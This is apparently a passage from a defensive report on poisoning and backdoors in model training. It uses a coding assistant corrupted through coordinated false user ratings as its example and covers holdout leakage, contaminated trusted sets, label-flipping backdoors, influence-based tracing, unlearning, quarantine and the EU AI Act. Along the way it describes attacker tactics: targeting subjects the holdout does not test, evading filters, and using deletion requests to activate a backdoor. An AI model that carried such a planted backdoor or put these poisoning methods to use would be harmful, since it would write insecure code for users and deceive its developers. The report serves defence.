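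Similarly, a developer might keep adjusting a data filter until the coding assistant passes the same 1,060 prompts. Some adjustments will help only on those prompts, so the final score will overstate how well the assistant does on others.

Dwork and colleagues' solution, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst can learn from the holdout. For each question, it compares the training result with the holdout result. If the two are close, it returns the training result. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy.

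Thresholdout compares each result on the training data with the result on the holdout, and it uses up part of a fixed budget when the two differ by more than a threshold. It can answer a very large number of queries if such differences are rare. But results on poisoned ratings may often differ from those on an independent holdout, which would soon exhaust the budget. Thresholdout also can't detect harm on subjects the holdout doesn't cover.

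A leak can spoil a holdout even if the developer uses it only once. If the test prompts pass through the same service that supplies training data, the candidate model may learn the answers. Suppose 40% of the prompts leak, and the candidate writes secure code for all of those but insecure code for 8% of the rest. Its overall rate of insecure code is 4.8%, slightly better than the current model's 5%. Newly written prompts on the same subject would reveal the higher rate.

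Leaking the holdout set to an attacker is especially damaging because it reveals which subjects the developer doesn't test. Attackers who haven't seen any of the prompts can still check a released model for the behaviour they planted. If it appears, the tests failed to stop it, and they can try the same subject again.

### Poison in the trusted set

Many defences rely on a clean trusted set. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested five of these defences with some poisoned data in that set.

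| What the defence does | Poison in the trusted set | Result with a clean set | Result with the poisoned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds poisoned images | 1 of 100 | 99.95% found | 3.11% found |
| Recognises backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | AUROC 0.999 | AUROC 0.628 |
| Removes a backdoor (I-BAU) | 8 of 1,000 | Attack succeeds 13% of the time | 82% |
| Removes a backdoor (Neural Cleanse) | 30 of 1,000 | Attack succeeds 19% of the time | 63% |
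| Trains despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | 91% accuracy | 82% accuracy |

A single bad image made the first detector almost useless. A developer who picks 100 examples at random from a dataset that is 1% poisoned has a 63% chance of including at least one poisoned example.

Human inspection helps with some kinds of poison. Zeng and colleagues asked 48 experts from three data-labelling companies to find poisoned images. The experts missed about 8% when the attacker had changed only the labels and 11% when the attacker had changed both labels and images. But they missed over 86% when the images had subtle changes and correct labels. For that kind of poison, inspection would reduce the 63% chance only to about 60%.

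Keenan and colleagues' method is much less fragile, probably because it averages over 2,500 trusted images. When 5% of those images contained the attack's trigger, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931. The chance of ranking a clean input as more suspicious than a triggered one therefore more than quadrupled, from 1.6% to 6.9%, though they describe the degradation as graceful. In a version that compared inputs with each class separately, AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Contamination with a different trigger had almost no effect, so the greatest danger is drawing the trusted set from the same source as the poisoned training data.

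Zeng and colleagues designed Meta-Sift to find clean examples within a poisoned dataset. It searches for a split where a model trained on one part performs as badly as possible on the other. This should separate poisoned examples from clean ones because they follow different patterns. In the team's tests, all the selected examples were clean under a wide range of attacks.

The method assumes that clean examples outnumber poisoned ones. This is true of the coding assistant's ratings as a whole, but 100 of the 160 ratings about file permissions come from the attacker, so the honest ones might look like the exceptions.

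### When the holdout's answers are wrong

A holdout can also be wrong because the people who wrote it share a mistaken belief. Suppose the security engineers all learned from a checklist that requires code to check that a user has logged in, but not that the user has permission to open the requested file. They would mark code as safe even if it let any logged-in user open everyone else's files.

Extra reviewers who learned from the same checklist would probably miss the flaw too, like the nine programmers who all overlooked the same missing check. Choosing reviewers from different companies may not be enough. Zeng and colleagues' experts came from three companies, and those who inspected the subtly altered images still missed most of the poisoned images.

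Comparing the candidate with the current model doesn't help either, because both are scored against the same wrong answers. A candidate that learned from the attacker to omit the ownership check would score as well as one that included it. Instead of relying on their own judgement, the engineers could run a program that logs in as one user and tries to open another user's file, but one of them would first have to suspect that the checklist was incomplete.

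## Tracing and removing bad contributions

Suppose the security engineers correct their checklist and test this month's candidate again. It now writes insecure code on 8% of the 1,060 file-permission prompts, compared with 5% for the current model, which is more than chance would explain. The developer has reason to suspect the new ratings but doesn't know which ones caused the rise, or whether anyone meant to cause it. The response has six steps:

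1. Stop the release and stop training on new ratings.
2. If users already have a worse model, restore an earlier one.
3. Find the data responsible.
4. Remove it.
5. Retrain from a sound earlier model on the remaining data.
6. Test the result on fresh prompts, because the old ones helped to decide which data to remove.

### Restoring an earlier model

OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, but choosing the right version can take longer. The engineers' old checklist would also have passed earlier poisoned candidates, so the current model may already be worse than older ones. The developer should rerun the corrected test on several old versions and restore the last one from before the problem increased.

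NSA, CISA and FBI's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, advises that gradual changes in performance probably come from natural changes in the data a system receives, while abrupt ones suggest an attack. By that rule, a rise of half a percentage point a month would not arouse suspicion, even if an attacker caused it.

If the developer uses a reward model, they must restore it too, because a reward model trained on false ratings would push the language model in the same direction again. Restoring the language model doesn't fix code that programmers have already accepted. The developer has to warn those programmers, and so needs to know which version of the model wrote each answer.

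### Records for tracing an attack

| Record | What the developer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Each rating's prompt, answer and vote, and the model version that wrote the answer | Find all ratings about file permissions, and warn users who received bad code |
| The time each rating arrived | Compare ratings from before and after the problem began |
| The account that sent it, and when that account opened | Group ratings that may come from one person |
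| The dataset versions that include the rating | List exactly what each training run used |
| Each model's starting weights, dataset version and settings | Repeat the training without suspect data, and find later models that inherited the problem |

The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend an append-only database for such records, in which staff can add entries but can't alter or erase old ones. A correction becomes a new entry, signed by the person who made it. The agencies also recommend signing the human feedback used in training. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, they advise stopping the run and auditing the data.

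These measures protect data from tampering after collection. They wouldn't stop the attacker's 100 ratings, which are authentic records of what twenty accounts submitted. But when the developer later needs to know what those accounts did, it can trust that nobody has changed the records.

### Holding new data in quarantine

A quarantine keeps new ratings out of training for a fixed period. This gives the developer time to find bad accounts before they affect the model, but it only delays the attack if nobody investigates. Suppose routine investigations have a 10% chance per week of catching each of the attacker's twenty accounts. After four weeks, about 13 accounts and 66 false ratings would remain, still more than the 60 honest ratings about file permissions. After twelve weeks, about six accounts and 28 false ratings would remain.

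The agencies recommend a similar delay for Wikipedia's snapshots, as Carlini and colleagues did earlier, but warn that it depends on reviewers being able to recognise malicious edits.

The main drawback of a quarantine is that the model learns from older data. With monthly training, ratings are about two weeks old on average when used, and a four-week quarantine would make them six weeks old. The delay is a much bigger problem for a product that changes quickly. If Cursor released a new version every five hours, a four-week quarantine would mean training on reactions to a model about 134 versions old.

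### Finding the responsible data

After an alarm, the developer can use the records to pick out suspect groups of ratings, such as ratings on file permissions from accounts opened in the same week. It can then test a group by retraining the model without it, much as it might test batches before release.

A control run makes the result easier to interpret. Suppose the developer removes 100 suspect ratings from the 160 about file permissions, and the rate of insecure code falls from about 8% back to 5%. The control run removes 100 of the 160 at random instead. That would leave about 38 false ratings and 22 honest ones, so most would still be false. If the rate stays near 8% in that run, the suspect ratings probably caused the increase.

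A developer can stop an attack without finding all the poison. The τ-Bench attack, for example, worked with 100 poisoned traces but hardly at all with 80. Removing 20 of the 100 would have made the attack seem to disappear, but adding another 20 could then have brought it back.

Influence estimates can suggest which ratings to examine without a separate training run for each. A standard version estimates how the loss on test prompts would change if the developer removed rating i from n ratings:

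change in test loss ≈ (1/n) × g_test · H⁻¹g_i

Here, g_test is the gradient for secure answers to the test prompts, and g_i is the gradient for the rating. H describes how the gradients change as the weights move. A negative result means removing the rating should make secure answers more likely. H is far too large to calculate exactly for a language model, so developers have to approximate it. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions to find poisoned examples for removal.

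The harm estimate for a single rating may be too noisy to show whether the rating is bad, but grouping accounts can help. Suppose each rating gets a harm score, which averages 0 for honest ratings and 1 for the attacker's, with a standard deviation of 3 for both. The average of one account's five ratings has a standard error of about 1.3, which is too large for the developer to reliably tell an attacker's account from an honest one. The average of all 100 false ratings has a standard error of 0.3, so an average of 1 is clearly distinguishable from 0.

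The developer should form the groups using evidence other than the scores, such as account opening dates or shared payment details, because picking the 100 highest scores would always produce a group that looked harmful. A high score may justify removing a rating, but it doesn't show intent, since honest mistakes can score just as high. Banning the account requires evidence of coordination or deceit, such as results from the account-level tests described earlier.

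### Judging a label search by the retrained model

Some methods search for bad labels inside the suspect model. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) studied FLIP, an attack that changes labels but not images, and found that this kind of search can work poorly. Changing 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 created a backdoor that worked on 99.7% of triggered test images.

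One check flagged an image if its label differed from those of the 20 most similar images. On an attack that made a model classify dogs as cats, the check had an AUROC of only 0.546 when it measured similarity using the poisoned model's own features. The AUROC was 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model that had not been trained on these labels. The poisoned model had learned to fit the false labels, so its features were little help in detecting them.

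Dey and Islam's main filter compares each image's DINOv2 features with the average for each class, and flags the image if it is closer to the average for a class other than its labelled one. They compared this filter with SPECTRE, an established defence that searches the poisoned model's features. For each method, they deleted the flagged images and retrained the model.

| Attack | Filter | Images deleted, out of 50,000 | Accuracy after retraining | Attack success after retraining |
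|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks classified as deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Trucks classified as deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Trucks classified as deer | DINOv2 filter | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dogs classified as cats | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dogs classified as cats | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dogs classified as cats | DINOv2 filter | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

The remaining 24.3% isn't entirely due to the attack, since a model trained on clean labels also classified 6.1% of the triggered dogs as cats.

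The defences also ranked differently after retraining than they did by detection score. On the dog attack, Confident Learning, a well-known method, had a slightly higher AUROC than the DINOv2 filter, 0.959 against 0.951. But when each deleted 2,728 images, the attack succeeded 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the filter. AUROC reflects how a method ranks all 50,000 images, but the method deletes only those at the top. A developer who chose by AUROC would have picked the worse defence on two of the four attacks.

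Finding more false labels didn't always help. In a test against an attacker who had prepared for the DINOv2 filter, one method caught 45% of the changed labels and another caught 28%. After retraining, the attack success rates were 22% and 24% respectively, too close to separate with three runs each. The prepared attacker could also evade the filter almost entirely. With a fixed limit on false alarms, the filter found only 1.4% of the changed labels, while the cruder check of neighbouring images found 58.5% of them.

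Dey and Islam tested only one dataset of small images, of a kind that DINOv2 already recognised well. For the coding assistant, an earlier model not trained on the suspect ratings might be better at finding them than the rejected candidate, provided it could recognise a missing permission check.

### Removing poison without full retraining

Retraining on a month's ratings is cheap enough that the developer can start again from a sound model, but repeating pretraining to remove a few hundred documents could cost tens of millions of dollars. Machine unlearning is meant to avoid that expense by adjusting a finished model until it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data.

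Early results were mixed. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) swapped labels between pairs of image classes, such as cats and trucks, and then tested whether unlearning could reverse the damage. Every method left some of the damage in place, though unlearning did reduce it. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues were more pessimistic in *Machine unlearning fails to remove data poisoning attacks* (2024).

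Later work has concentrated on a harder problem, in which the developer has found only some of the poison. Full retraining doesn't solve it. If an attacker placed 600 poisoned documents in a corpus, 250 were enough to create a backdoor, and the developer found and removed 300, retraining would create the backdoor again from the remaining 300. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) introduced an unlearning method for this situation. The method removed poison more effectively than the one it built on, and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

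*MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning under the easier assumption that the model's owner had already identified the poison. The results still varied greatly with the type of attack and its setting. One method preserved the model's accuracy when it had to remove the effect of 2,500 poisoned images, but not when it had to remove the effect of 5,000.

These experiments on image classifiers give little reason to rely on unlearning for a large language model. Unlearning may be useful as a temporary measure, but the developer would have to test the resulting model as thoroughly as a new one.

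### What official guidance and law require

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages groups such as federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the agencies' guidance, which is advisory. The guidance recommends keeping records, verifying a system again whenever new data or user feedback enters the model, and protecting that feedback like other training data.

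It also recommends adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, although the 250-document experiment suggests this would do little against a backdoor with a rare trigger.

The two articles of the EU AI Act most relevant to poisoned data cover only high-risk systems. One of them, Article 10, as the European Commission publishes it, requires suitable practices for managing training, validation and test data, including where the data comes from and how the provider collects, labels and cleans it. The datasets must also be free of errors "to the best extent possible".

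Article 15 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's text, requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning attacks. If a system keeps learning after release, providers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. The article mentions backup plans as one possible way to make a system robust, but doesn't require them.

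Neither article applies yet. An amending law published by the Council of the EU (2026) moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to:

- **2 December 2027** for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules.

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally won't have to comply unless their design changes significantly. A system that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act can count as meeting those in Article 15.

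An ordinary coding assistant probably isn't high-risk under the EU AI Act. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate cybersecurity duties under Article 55, which *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines alongside Article 15. Articles 10 and 15 don't specifically require an append-only database, a quarantine or a record of who sent each rating, so a provider has to decide which measures are appropriate.

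### Keeping records while protecting privacy

Detailed records about contributors help a developer trace an attack, but they can also expose what people asked and how they voted. The AI Act leaves EU data protection law in force, including people's right to have personal data erased in some circumstances. The agencies that recommend tracking the origin of data also recommend collecting as little personal data as possible and anonymising it.

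One compromise is to replace each account name with a code made using a secret key, which a separate team holds. The same account always gets the same code, so investigators can group its ratings without seeing the name. The developer can delete the link between ratings and accounts after a set period, such as six months, but an attack discovered after eight months would then be much harder to trace. Under EU law, the coded records remain personal data while the developer can still identify the people behind them. Looking for Sybils may also require network addresses or payment details, which reveal more than the ratings do.

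Ratings are difficult to erase from an append-only database. The developer could store the ratings separately and put only their keyed hashes in the permanent record. It could then delete a rating on request and still show that one had been there. But after a deletion, it could no longer repeat the original training run exactly, which would make later comparisons less reliable.

Attackers can also exploit deletion requests. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that users could submit data designed to make unlearning slow and compute-intensive, then ask the company to remove it. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists attacks that use unlearning to create a backdoor. For instance, an attacker might submit poisoned records along with others that cancel their effect, then request deletion of the records that cancel it. A developer that unlearns data on request therefore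 needs to retest the model afterwards, even if it has added no new data.
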